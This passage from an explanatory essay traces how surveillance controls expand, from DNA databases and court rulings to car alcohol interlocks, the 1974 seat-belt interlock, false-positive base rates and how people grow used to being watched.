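Supporters also argue that each new group resembles one already covered. If police can sample robbers, it seems odd to leave out burglars. If they already take a suspect's fingerprints, a cheek swab may seem like a small addition. The fingerprint comparison is reasonable for a DNA profile that police use only to identify someone, but weaker for the sample itself, which contains information about health and family. Because almost every group resembles some other group, the argument from resemblance provides no stopping point.

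Supporters can also cite the case of the Bornholm burglar, which showed the value of storing DNA traces from burglaries. But it is not evidence for the extension that parliament passed in 2005, because the police caught him without registering any known burglars. To justify the extension, supporters would have needed to estimate how many more crimes the police would solve by keeping burglars' profiles.

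Norwegian politicians declared their reform a success after about six months. The number of samples from crime scenes had doubled, and half of the unidentified profiles had matched a known person. But Johanne Yttri Dahl's doctoral thesis, *DNA* (2009), found that persuasive but faulty statistics had played an important part early in the decision to expand the database. For *En god og en dårlig nyhet* (2016), Dahl and Lomell examined police records and had little doubt that DNA affects the detection rate for common crimes such as theft. Even so, a higher detection rate does not show how much of the benefit came from registering more people and how much from collecting more traces.

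### When one step makes the next likelier

Critics of each extension usually warn of a slippery slope. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, offers a way to test such warnings in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which you might like, materially increases the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A must therefore make B more likely, not just come before it.

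He describes several ways this can happen, and some of them fit DNA databases well:

- **Lower costs.** His example is gun registration, which would make confiscation cheaper because the government would know which homes to search. In the same way, a DNA database for convicted people pays for the laboratories and software that a database of arrested people would also need.
- **Changed attitudes.** People may infer from an existing law that its principle is acceptable, and then object less to a wider one.
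- **Small changes.** Each extension may seem too minor to be worth a fight, even if the whole series would have provoked one.
- **Equal treatment.** A court or legislature may decide that it is unfair to cover one group and leave out a similar one.
- **Enforcement needs.** Volokh (2022), in *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, imagines people who would rather keep marijuana legal. If it is banned anyway, some of them may prefer strict enforcement to a law that people ignore.

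Denmark is the clearest case of one step making the next more likely. By 2004 the police had stored many DNA traces from burglaries. Each trace was useful only if they could match it to someone, so every trace they added made it more valuable to register burglars. Parliament might have registered burglars anyway, but the stored traces gave it a reason that did not exist in 2000.

Volokh also explains when slippage is unlikely. If voters are fully rational, have unlimited time and have "single-peaked" preferences, a policy that is unpopular today will still be unpopular after a smaller step towards it. Single-peaked means that each voter has a favourite policy and likes others less the further they are from it. Preferences about DNA databases may not fit this pattern. A voter who distrusts the police might want no database at all, but prefer a universal one to a partial one, which falls most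 heavily on groups that the police already arrest more often. Once a partial database exists and she cannot abolish it, she may support extending it to everyone.

In 2006, a year after the Danish extension, the Danish Council on Ethics published *Et DNA-profil-register, som omfatter alle borgere i Danmark?*, on whether a register should include every citizen. In a Norwegian survey, 43% supported storing every newborn's DNA profile for police use and 44% opposed it, according to The Local's *Nearly half Norway would give police newborn DNA* (2014). The idea had wide support, but the survey doesn't show that the existing database created it.

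American states provide better evidence on whether one step leads to another. By 2013 all 50 states collected DNA from convicted felons, but only 28 had laws allowing collection from some or all arrested people. Some of the other 22 may have passed such laws since, and the 28 may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much their voters feared crime. But collecting from felons clearly did not force a state to collect from arrested people within a few years.

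An extension that follows an early decision might not have happened without it. Volokh notes on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that once a law has passed, people easily believe that powerful social forces made it inevitable.

### New purposes, new capabilities and fewer safeguards

Besides covering more people, serving more purposes and collecting more detail, surveillance can expand when a government keeps its purpose the same but weakens the safeguards. Markus Naarttijärvi, who studies Swedish surveillance law, makes this point in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He adds that new technology can reveal more under an old law.

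His main example began with people who had few rights. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed the security service to tap the phones of foreigners it suspected of belonging to terrorist organisations but could not safely deport. The law usually covered no more than three people a year. Official committees rejected wider versions in 1988 and 1989, and one ruled out any further exceptions.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later bombings in London and Madrid, the government changed its mind. A 2007 law gave the security service wider powers of preventive surveillance, and the government cited the old law on foreigners as a precedent. The old law had existed for more than three decades by then, so it can hardly have been enough on its own to bring about the new one. But it made the new law easier to defend once the attacks had created demand for it.

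Sweden then weakened the safeguards. The 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. A review found this hard to prove, and in 2015 Sweden replaced the requirement with a test of "significant risk" and set an even lower threshold for people linked to a dangerous organisation. Naarttijärvi argues that such changes attract less attention than new powers because they are technical.

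New capabilities can also expand the group of people police can identify through DNA, without any change to the rules for police databases. Genetic genealogists identify a suspect from relatives who have uploaded their own DNA to family-history websites, so the suspect need not have submitted any. About 30 million people have used such sites, according to Criminal Legal News' *DNA Databases Privacy Concerns and Noble Cause Bias*, and a genealogist with access to all their profiles could conceivably identify every American.

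*Moderne DNA analyser i politiarbeid* (2026), by Norway's biotechnology advisory board, Bioteknologirådet, recommends letting investigators combine genealogy and commercial databases with DNA phenotyping, which predicts physical traits from a DNA trace. The board considers the risk low if the police keep this use limited.

DNA collections outside the police can also gain new purposes. In 2018 Norway's parliament allowed researchers to use blood samples that hospitals had taken to screen newborns for disease. *Scientific citizenship's youngest domain* describes this as function creep that happened with little involvement from ordinary citizens. The children can opt out when they turn sixteen.

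### The Supreme Court allows DNA collection on arrest

In 2009 police in Maryland arrested Alonzo King for threatening a group of people with a shotgun. They swabbed his cheek, and his profile matched DNA from an unsolved 2003 rape. A court convicted him of the rape and sentenced him to life in prison.

King argued that the police had searched his body without any reason to suspect him of the rape. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. It held that police may, as part of routine booking, take DNA from people they have validly arrested for a serious offence.

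Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that a cheek swab is a search. But he thought the state has a strong interest in knowing whom it is holding, including the person's criminal history, which can affect bail and the safety of jail staff. He compared the swab to fingerprinting, and reasoned that it is quick and painless and that someone under arrest can expect less privacy. He also relied on limits in Maryland's law, which allowed the DNA to be used only for identification, delayed analysis until after a first court hearing and required the state to destroy the sample if the case did not end in a conviction.

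Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the police already knew who King was. The DNA result arrived months after his arrest, and it solved another crime. Scalia also argued that the majority's limit to serious offences would not last, because DNA identifies someone arrested for a traffic offence just as well as someone arrested for assault. He accepted that the ruling would help solve crimes, but said taking DNA from everyone who boards a plane or applies for a driving licence would do so too.

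Scalia's objection shows that the majority's reasoning could support a wider rule, but not that it will. Volokh advises asking whether later judges and legislators are likely to keep to a limit, rather than whether someone can define one. The ruling also leaves open how far the same reasoning applies to detained migrants, since many have not been arrested for any crime.

### Britain has to delete profiles

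Britain had gone further than Maryland by keeping the DNA of people who were never convicted. When its database began in 1995, police had to destroy the samples and profiles of people who were neither convicted nor cautioned. A 2001 law let them keep DNA from anyone they had charged, even if a court later cleared the person. It also prevented people who had volunteered a sample, for example to rule themselves out, from withdrawing their consent. A 2003 law extended collection and retention to anyone aged ten or over who was arrested for a qualifying offence, even without a charge.

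Tony Blair, then prime minister, said in 2000 he wanted to profile virtually the whole active criminal population. The number of DNA profiles rose from about 737,000 that year to 5.6 million in 2008, although about one in ten may have been duplicates. Skinner and Wienroth report that by 2009 the database covered roughly 10% of the population of England and Wales.

Two people from Sheffield challenged the rules. Police arrested one of them, a child known as S, for attempted robbery in January 2001 (Amelung and Machado, 2019, *Affected for good or for evil*), and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against the other, Michael Marper. Both asked the police to delete their DNA and fingerprints, and British courts rejected their claims.

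In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that keeping the applicants' DNA and fingerprints violated their right to respect for private life. The court accepted that DNA helps to detect crime but objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate nature" of a power that applied regardless of the seriousness of the offence or the suspect's age, and with no time limit. It considered DNA samples especially intrusive because they contain health information, and it worried that the police were treating innocent people like convicted ones.

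The two judgments conflict less than they appear to, because *King* was about collecting DNA on arrest, while *S and Marper* was about indefinitely keeping the DNA of people without convictions. Maryland's duty to destroy samples might have met much of the European court's objection. US federal law is less protective, because people whose cases end without a conviction generally have to send the FBI official proof before it removes their profiles.

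The British government took four years to fully implement the ruling. Between December 2012 and September 2013 it oversaw the destruction of about 7,753,000 samples and the deletion of about 1,766,000 profiles, equal to nearly a third of the 2008 total. The samples destroyed included those of convicted people, because the new rules required police to destroy every sample once a laboratory had produced a profile from it.

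The police kept the profiles of convicted adults indefinitely. They could still keep some profiles from people charged with serious offences but not convicted, usually for three years. Skinner and Wienroth argue that the stricter rules helped secure the database's future, at least for now.

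## Interlocks in cars: from convicted drivers to every driver

An ignition interlock is meant to prevent a crime, whereas a DNA profile helps the police find someone after one. The device can stop a car from starting, and it also monitors the driver and keeps a log. Over about 25 years, American states have extended its use from the worst drink-drivers to nearly all convicted ones.

### How an ignition interlock works

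The device measures the alcohol in a driver's breath and uses it to estimate blood alcohol concentration (BAC), in grams per decilitre of blood. Most American states set the legal limit for driving at 0.08, and Utah sets it at 0.05. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes most of the following steps:

1. The driver blows into the device before starting the car.
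2. The device compares the result with a preset threshold, usually 0.02. This is far below the legal limit, so the device can block someone who could lawfully drive a different car.
3. If the result is below the threshold, the engine starts. If it is above, the engine stays off and the driver has to blow again.
4. The device asks for another breath every 20 to 30 minutes during the journey. This catches a driver who got a sober friend to start the car, or who started drinking after setting off.
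5. The device logs every test, along with when the engine ran. A log with hardly any journeys suggests that the driver has parked this car and is using another.
6. A technician inspects the device every 30 to 60 days for signs of tampering. The company that supplies it normally downloads the log and reports violations to a court, probation office or licensing agency, depending on the state.

The interlock can prevent a parked car from starting, but if the driver fails a retest while driving, it only sounds the horn and flashes the lights until the driver switches the car off. It does not cut the engine, because a sudden loss of power on a motorway would endanger everyone nearby.

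In some states, the law also delays the device's removal if the log shows violations. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports that the Governors Highway Safety Association found these laws can reduce repeat offences.

Interlocks also test people who have never been convicted. A 2010 New York law requires one on every vehicle that a convicted drink-driver owns or operates, according to *Using Rural–Urban Continuum Codes (RUCCS) to Examine Alcohol-Related Motor Vehicle Crash Injury*. An interlock without a camera can't identify the driver, so a wife who borrows her husband's car has to blow into it too, and her results go into his log.

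### From repeat offenders to first offenders

The earliest American programmes were mostly voluntary. According to Temple University, an offender could accept an interlock to get his licence back sooner, or a judge could order one for a repeat offender. The bargain was similar to that of the ankle tag, but the interlock replaced a driving ban instead of jail. A ban was easier to ignore than jail, and CrimeSolutions cites research showing that more than half of drivers who lose their licences for drink-driving keep driving.

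States then began to require interlocks. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) counted the laws in force each July in the District of Columbia and every state except California, where the rules differed between counties.

| Year | No group required | Repeat offenders only | Repeat offenders and those with a very high BAC | All offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
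| 2001 | 34 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2007 | 22 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2013 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| 2019 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 29 |

A very high BAC here means 0.15 or more, nearly twice the usual legal limit. By October 2021, 30 states required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving, according to *Where Do States Stand on Ignition Interlock Devices?* (2021) by NCSL, an association of state legislatures.

Interlocks spread as the DNA databases did, from the offenders the public feared most to those it feared less. But these laws added only people convicted of drink-driving. States did not go on to require interlocks for people who had merely been arrested, though many of them did extend DNA collection to arrestees.

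### What the studies found

Legislators who wanted to extend interlocks to first offenders had better evidence than those who wanted to add burglars to a DNA database. *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a 2004 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found one randomised trial and ten other controlled trials. In the randomised trial, the reoffending rate was 64% lower among drivers with an interlock than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 37% to 79%). Even the smallest reduction in that range is a large effect.

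Neither the randomised trial nor the other studies gave any evidence that the benefit lasted after the device was removed. The reviewers warned that most of the studies were of poor quality and that few offenders chose an interlock when they had the choice. Those who did may already have been more determined to stop drink-driving, although this could not explain the randomised trial's result.

This finding means the interlock fails if its aim is to change a driver's habits, and the money might be better spent on treating his drinking. But the interlock works if the aim is to keep a drunk person from driving, and then the obvious response is to leave it in longer. This second reading leads towards fitting a device permanently to every car, because its effect can't wear off after removal if nobody ever removes it.

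Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe (2016) tested whether interlock laws save lives. They compared crash deaths rather than reoffending rates, because only a small share of drunk journeys end in a crash. Their data covered all 50 states from 1999 to 2013, and during those years 18 states started requiring interlocks for everyone convicted of drink-driving. They measured how the death rate changed in those states after the law, and subtracted the change in the other 32 over the same period. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all the states equally, such as safer cars.

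After adjustment, states with the requirement had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year, 15% fewer than the 5.5 in other states. The review article *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives the confidence interval for this difference of 0.8 deaths as 0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Records of drivers' alcohol levels were also incomplete. When Kaufman and Wiebe looked only at ten states with better records, they found no statistically significant difference between alcohol-related crashes and others, although ten states may be too few to detect one.

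Teoh and colleagues compared drunk drivers in fatal crashes with drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was drunk, in the same state and the same three months. Bad weather, cheap petrol or a new speed limit should affect both groups, whereas an interlock law should mainly affect the drunk drivers. Compared with having no law, an interlock law for repeat offenders was associated with 9% fewer drivers over the legal limit in fatal crashes. The figure was 20% for laws that also covered drivers with a very high blood alcohol concentration, and 26% for laws that covered all offenders.

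An earlier version of the study, by Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2018) under the same title, used data up to 2014 and found reductions of 3%, 8% and 16%. These fall in the same order, which supports the view that broader laws have larger effects. But the estimates grew so much with five more years of data that they are not very precise.

A 26% reduction also seems too large to come from the devices alone, because many offenders never install the required interlock. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the laws may also deter people with no conviction, who drink less or take a taxi to avoid getting one. If so, part of the benefit depends on the interlock being an expensive and embarrassing punishment. A sensor in everyone's car would not have that deterrent effect, though a sensor that worked well enough might not need it.

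### Section 24220 and every new car

An interlock for offenders cannot stop a drunk driver who has never been convicted. In January 2019, a man in Kentucky whose blood alcohol was nearly four times the legal limit hit the car of the Abbas family, from Michigan, and killed all five people in it. Rana Abbas Taylor, whose sister died in the crash, became a campaigner, and Congress included a measure named after the family in the 2021 infrastructure law, as section 24220.

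Section 24220 allows systems that monitor how someone drives to identify whether they may be impaired, systems that measure whether the driver's BAC is at or above the legal limit, and systems that do both. All of them must work passively and accurately. The requirement to "prevent or limit" driving also allows milder responses than keeping the car from starting, such as imposing a low maximum speed.

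The definition does not require the last steps of the offender's interlock, which are a log, an inspection and a report to an authority. Chris Swonger, who leads the trade association for American distillers and supports the law, told the Associated Press that there would be "no sharing of data", according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. But the definition does not forbid a log either, and NHTSA lists privacy among the issues it must settle before it can propose a rule.

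The technology for ordinary cars was developed separately from offenders' interlocks. In 2008 NHTSA and a carmakers' group started the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a research programme to develop breath and touch sensors that any manufacturer could license. The touch sensor is meant to measure alcohol by shining light into the skin. Only a few states required interlocks for all offenders at that time, so this work began before the device had proved itself on convicted drivers across the country. The offenders' interlock may have made it easier to imagine a car that prevents drunk driving, but the crash and the family's campaign seem to have mattered more to the timing of the law.

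### How the regulator widened the target

In January 2024 NHTSA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a step in which an agency asks the public for information before drafting a rule. NHTSA set out three options consistent with the law: detecting alcohol, monitoring the driver, or both.

NHTSA also interpreted "impaired" to include drowsy and distracted driving, though its notice concentrated on alcohol. It had two reasons for including them. Distraction caused an estimated 12,400 deaths in 2021, almost as many as the 12,600 caused by alcohol. The cameras and other sensors that might detect a drunk driver might also detect one who was falling asleep or looking at a phone. NHTSA left out drugs other than alcohol because the technology and tests for them were not mature enough.

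The second reason, which supporters of DNA databases also gave, is that the equipment will be there anyway, so it might as well do more. Some of the law's supporters had already asked for a wider function. An advocate who sat on a working group convened by two of the law's sponsors wrote in Streetsblog USA's *The ultimate solution to impaired driving is within reach* (2023) that "comprehensive function should be the goal". This is hardly function creep by Koops's definition, because NHTSA announced the wider purpose openly and asked for public comment, receiving more than 3,000 responses. But a driver who supports the law because of drunk drivers might feel differently about a camera that tracks where she looks.

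### Where the rule stands in late 2026

NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline and had still not proposed a rule in late October 2026, Blaze Media reported. The law allows up to three more years if no standard can yet meet the general requirements for car safety rules, which include being practicable and having an objective test. Manufacturers then get two to three years to comply, Streetsblog USA reported. If NHTSA used the whole extension, it would have to finish by November 2027, and the technology would become compulsory in new cars only, between late 2029 and late 2030.

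NHTSA's report to Congress in February 2026 gave no date and described several obstacles. No car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit. Some state governments were trying out breath sensors in their own vehicles, but these were not passive because drivers had to blow towards them. Camera systems were becoming common, but most were designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

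The technology is hard to test because NHTSA can't get consistent results by putting a drunk person in every model of car. Its engineers have built a prototype machine that simulates the breath of someone who has been drinking. They also have to decide what a car should do if it detects alcohol while it is moving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

Opponents in Congress have attacked the law itself. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, tried to cut off its funding, and the House of Representatives defeated him by 268 votes to 164 in early 2026. Another bill, to repeal the requirement, was then waiting for a committee vote. In July Scott Perry, a Republican from Pennsylvania, was promoting repeal through the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

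"Kill switch" suggests that someone outside the car can turn it off. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, wrote that the law would let the government control people's cars. Section 24220 doesn't require a remote connection, and Consumer Reports rejected the claim in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. Massie's own objection is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on officials controlling the car. He imagined a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. Her car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down, leaving her stuck in the snow with nobody to appeal to.

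The technology could also reach most buyers without a federal rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, plans to add features that prevent impaired driving to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering adding information about the technology to its new-car ratings. Manufacturers compete for such ratings, so they might fit the sensors widely even while the rule is stalled.

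### Why the same device makes more mistakes among the public

Massie's snowstorm is an example of a false positive, in which a test wrongly flags someone. The share of blocks that are wrong depends on the device and on the base rate, which is the share of attempted starts that are by drunk drivers. The base rate is much lower among the public than among drivers whom a court has ordered to use an interlock.

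Suppose a device blocks 99% of attempts to start the car by drunk drivers and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 attempts by sober drivers. Suppose also that drivers ordered to use the device are drunk for 2% of their attempts, and the general public for 0.1%. All four figures are illustrative.

| | Ordered drivers | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Drunk attempts | 20,000 | 1,000 |
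| Drunk attempts blocked | 19,800 | 990 |
| Sober attempts | 980,000 | 999,000 |
| Sober attempts blocked | 980 | 999 |
| All blocks | 20,780 | 1,989 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 4.7% | 50.2% |

The device makes almost the same number of false blocks in both groups, because nearly everyone who starts a car is sober. But it has 20 times fewer drunk drivers to catch among the public, so the false blocks make up half of the total instead of a twentieth. As a formula, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of drunk starts that the device blocks and *f* the share of sober starts that it blocks, then the share of blocks that are wrong is

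*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

As *p* gets smaller, so does *sp*, while *f*(1 − *p*) hardly changes. A device can therefore work well for years on convicted drivers and then give poor results when a legislature extends it to everyone, even if *s* and *f* stay the same.

The base rate may be even lower. NHTSA's 2026 report cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode were one trip, about 1 trip in 1,800, or 0.056%, would involve an impaired driver. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of the same device's blocks would be wrong.

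The NHTSA report says that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers blocked and drunk drivers missed. This looks too low. One in a thousand of 227 billion annual trips is 227 million, and the report does not explain its smaller number. Carmakers' estimate also seems low. Their trade association told NHTSA in 2024 that a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 could stop thousands of sober drivers each day. With that many trips, the figure would be about 62,000 a day.

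For only 5% of its blocks to be wrong, as among drivers ordered to use interlocks, a device in every car could wrongly block only about 1 sober trip in 34,000, based on NHTSA's figures. That would require more than 99.9% accuracy, and NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim even close to 99.9%.

The new sensors' task is also harder than the old ones'. An offender's interlock has a threshold of about 0.02, so it mostly has to distinguish some alcohol from none. A sensor in an ordinary car has to let someone drive at 0.07 and stop them at 0.09, without requiring them to blow into a tube. NHTSA says the error rate around the legal limit is still unacceptably high.

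The technology could still do more good than harm, because a wrong block usually does much less harm than a fatal crash. NHTSA estimates that deaths from alcohol-impaired driving cost society about $165 billion in 2023. If the device in the example prevented 99% of that cost and wrongly blocked 227 million trips, the benefit would be roughly $700 per wrong block. This estimate assumes that every drunk driver the device blocks stays off the road, and it leaves out the price of the sensors. Even so, $700 is a lot compared with a two-minute wait before trying again, but not compared with being stranded at night in the cold.

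How a car responds to a failed test matters as much as the test's accuracy. A car that offered a second test by a more precise method would turn most false positives into short delays. Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If a camera system misclassified an eye condition as drunkenness, a driver with that condition would have trouble every morning while other drivers had none, and an average error rate would hide the difference.

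### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Every new car in the United States once had an interlock, though only for about a year. *Buckling Up* (2004), a report by the Transportation Research Board of the US National Academies, covers most of this history.

In the early 1970s most Americans didn't wear seat belts. NHTSA wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags. From January 1972 it let manufacturers choose between automatic protection and a reminder, a light and buzzer that went on for at least a minute if someone in the front seat was unbelted. Nearly all chose the reminder. Drivers soon learned to get around it by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it.

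When air bags fell behind schedule, NHTSA ordered an interlock as a stopgap. From August 1973, the interlock had to keep every model year 1974 car from starting unless the driver was seated and the front belts were fastened or pulled out by more than four inches. In many cars, a belt buckled before the driver sat down did not count.

NHTSA did little testing first. The only trial the Transportation Research Board could find used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a reminder, and 56% in cars with a reminder and an interlock. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

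Belt use rose sharply at first. In a survey at 138 sites in and around six cities, 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. In another survey, in 19 cities, the figures were about 67% and 28%. But use fell over time as owners disconnected or bypassed the interlocks.

The rental trial was misleading because people rarely tamper with a car they have to give back. Results from convicted drivers are a poor guide to the public for a similar reason: an offender faces an inspection every month or two and a penalty for interfering with the device, while the owner of an ordinary car faces neither. If a sensor annoyed enough people, some would cover it or pay somebody to remove it, possibly without anyone finding out.

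Drivers also complained to their representatives in letters whose "volume and vehemence" impressed members of the House, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The members voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Louis Wyman, a Republican from New Hampshire, sponsored the ban. By the beginning of November 1974, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet had little doubt that drivers would get relief from the requirement (*Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?*).

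The U.S. Congress had already enacted the ban by then. *Public Law 93-492*, dated 27 October 1974, gave the government 60 days to rewrite its standard. It barred any federal safety standard from requiring a seat-belt interlock or a continuous buzzer, or even accepting one as a way of complying. The same Act made it illegal for manufacturers, dealers and garages to disable required safety equipment, except these two devices, so a dealer could switch them off for a customer.

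Congress also made it harder for NHTSA to require anything other than belts. To do so, NHTSA generally had to hold an oral hearing and then give Congress 60 days to reject the standard by a vote of both houses. The reaction against the interlock therefore also delayed air bags, which the interlock had been a substitute for.

The ban still exists in a weaker form. Until 2012, a standard could not "require or allow" a manufacturer to comply by using a belt interlock, according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. The current text, *49 U.S.C. § 30124* in the U.S. Code, prohibits only requiring one, so a manufacturer can now choose to fit a belt interlock. Congress took nearly 40 years to make that change.

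The seat-belt interlock started with everyone who bought a new car, including members of Congress and people who wrote to them, and it lasted little more than one model year. This fits Doctorow's claim that a control does better if it starts with people whose complaints nobody hears. But the interlock also had faults that would have annoyed any group. Drivers had to buckle up even to move the car a few metres or sit with the engine idling. It also got in the way of most drivers, because most did not wear belts, whereas a perfectly accurate alcohol sensor would affect only drunk drivers. False positives therefore matter a lot politically, because each one gives a sober voter the same reason to write to Congress that unbelted drivers had in 1974.

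### Blocking a driver or warning him

Any interlock, including one on an AI agent, raises the choice between blocking and warning, and seat belts provide some of the few direct comparisons. On the road, belt use was more than twice as high in cars with the interlock as in cars with the buzzer. After the ban, NHTSA required only a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. Researchers then observed drivers leaving a car-rental terminal at Phoenix airport and found that 13.1% of those with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific reason for the length of the chime.

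A longer reminder might have worked better. The Phoenix researchers concluded that the most effective system would keep its light on until the driver buckled up. Belt use rose to 75% by 2002, mainly because states passed belt laws and police enforced them. That year it was 80% where police could stop a car just for an unfastened belt, and 69% elsewhere. Congress had got rid of the interlock but still wanted drivers to wear belts, and police took over part of the enforcement.

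NHTSA points out that a warning may help a drowsy or distracted driver pay attention again, but it can't make a drunk driver sober. A drunk driver may also be too impaired to judge whether to ignore the warning.

Both approaches are in use at once for speed limiters. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses a camera, a digital map or both to work out the speed limit. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car makes a sound, vibrates the accelerator or pushes it back, or gently slows down. The driver can override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the car is next started.

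In the United States, the stricter version has started with dangerous drivers. In 2025, Virginia and Washington State passed laws providing for speed limiters in the cars of some people with serious speeding or reckless-driving records. These devices are meant to hold the car to the speed limit, and the driver can't simply turn them off. As with the first alcohol interlocks, a driver may be able to accept one instead of losing their licence.

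| Control | Who has to have it | What it does | Can the driver override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol ignition interlock | convicted drink-drivers in most US states | blocks the start | no |
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | everyone with a new US car | blocked the start | no, but many disconnected it |
| Speed assistance | everyone with a new EU car | warns or resists | yes |
| Court-ordered speed limiter | some dangerous drivers in a few US states | holds the car to the limit | no |
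| Impairment detection, section 24220 | everyone with a new US car, if NHTSA issues a rule | prevents or limits driving | undecided |

The strict controls that have lasted cover only people with a record, and drivers can override the one that covers everybody in the EU. Five examples are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A convicted driver will accept a device that can prevent his car from starting because he would otherwise lose his licence, while other drivers have no such reason.

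Speed limiters also reached the general public in Europe without being imposed on offenders first, which counts against the idea that monitoring has to begin with the powerless. Europe's version spread because it restricted drivers less. It could become stricter later, since a software update might be enough to remove the override from cars already on the road. The same EU law requires new cars to have a standard connection for an alcohol interlock. The interlock itself is optional, but the connection would make it easier for a government to extend interlocks to more drivers.

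## How people and courts get used to being watched

People who don't complain about a control may have stopped noticing it, may approve of it, or may dislike it but see no point in objecting. These reactions look alike from outside, so an official who wants to extend the control can present all of them as consent. But people who are resigned to a camera may vote to remove it as soon as that seems possible, while those who approve of it will defend it.

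### Telling habituation, approval and resignation apart

Suppose a landlord puts a camera in the lobby of a block of flats, and two years later nobody complains about it. One resident no longer notices it. Another is glad of it because her parcels used to disappear. A third asked the landlord twice to take it down and then gave up.

A researcher could start to tell them apart by asking each resident, without mentioning the camera, to list everything in the building that records her. The landlord could then open another, equally convenient entrance without a camera.

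| State | Does she list the camera? | Does she switch to the other entrance? |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | often not | not because of the camera, unless somebody reminds her of it |
| Approval | probably | no |
| Resignation | probably | yes |

Someone who keeps using a lobby with a camera may still hate the camera if the other entrance is less convenient. DHS offered a free flight home to migrants who disliked their ankle monitors, but accepting meant leaving the country, so keeping the monitor didn't show that a migrant had accepted it. Schwitzgebel's participants in the 1960s had a better alternative because they could hand back the equipment. Those who kept wearing it may have got used to it or liked the idea, but they were probably not resigned to it. Many owners of 1974 cars disconnected the seat-belt interlock, so at least some of the early rise in belt use came from people who had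 neither got used to the device nor come to approve of it.

Researchers who look only at behaviour can miss differences in attitude. In *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, Liu and Lee surveyed 356 American internet users about being watched by governments, companies and other individuals. Respondents' acceptance of surveillance depended on whether an institution or another person was watching, but they did about as much to protect themselves in all three cases.

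### Not noticing surveillance and coming to like it

In *Normalizing Surveillance*, Selinger and Rhee (2021) tried to explain why privacy scholars worry about normalisation even though ideas of privacy have always changed. They described two psychological dynamics, which Evan Selinger, a philosopher, discussed again in *Privacy Nicks*, co-written with Woodrow Hartzog and Johanna Gunawan.

"Unexceptional habituation" occurs when people encounter surveillance so often that it no longer seems worth thinking about. Similarly, someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day may stop reading the requests. "Favorably disposed normalization" occurs when routinely being watched leads people to think that surveillance is acceptable or even desirable.

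People who get used to surveillance may stop noticing it, and so have no occasion to object, even though their opinion of it hasn't changed. If reminded, they may object as strongly as ever. People who come to approve of surveillance have changed their opinion, and they could also approve of it in places where they haven't been watched before. Campaigners are concerned about this change of opinion when they warn that closely monitored schoolchildren will accept more intrusive monitoring as adults.

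*Surveillance Normalization* (2023) similarly argues that people who got used to COVID-19 testing and controls risk looking favourably on government surveillance unrelated to health, including police surveillance that already falls unequally on racial minorities. This would require their attitude toward health measures to carry over to other kinds of surveillance. It may not, especially if they accepted the health measures because they expected them to end.

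### The psychology behind the claim

Most support for the idea that people come to like being watched comes from experiments on other topics. Robert Zajonc's work in the 1960s on the "mere exposure effect" suggested that repeated exposure alone makes people like things more. For example, you may prefer a stranger who has been sitting next to you to one across the room, even if you've never spoken. By analogy, someone who passes a camera every day might come to like it.

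The analogy is loose, because a camera can lead to a fine or a dismissal, while a silent neighbour does nothing to you. Mere exposure seems to explain attitudes to a doorbell camera that never causes trouble better than it explains attitudes to an ankle monitor that hurts.

The psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people judge whether something is normal by combining how common it is with how good they think it is. So if surveillance becomes more common, people may come to see it as more normal, even if they have learned nothing new about its merits.

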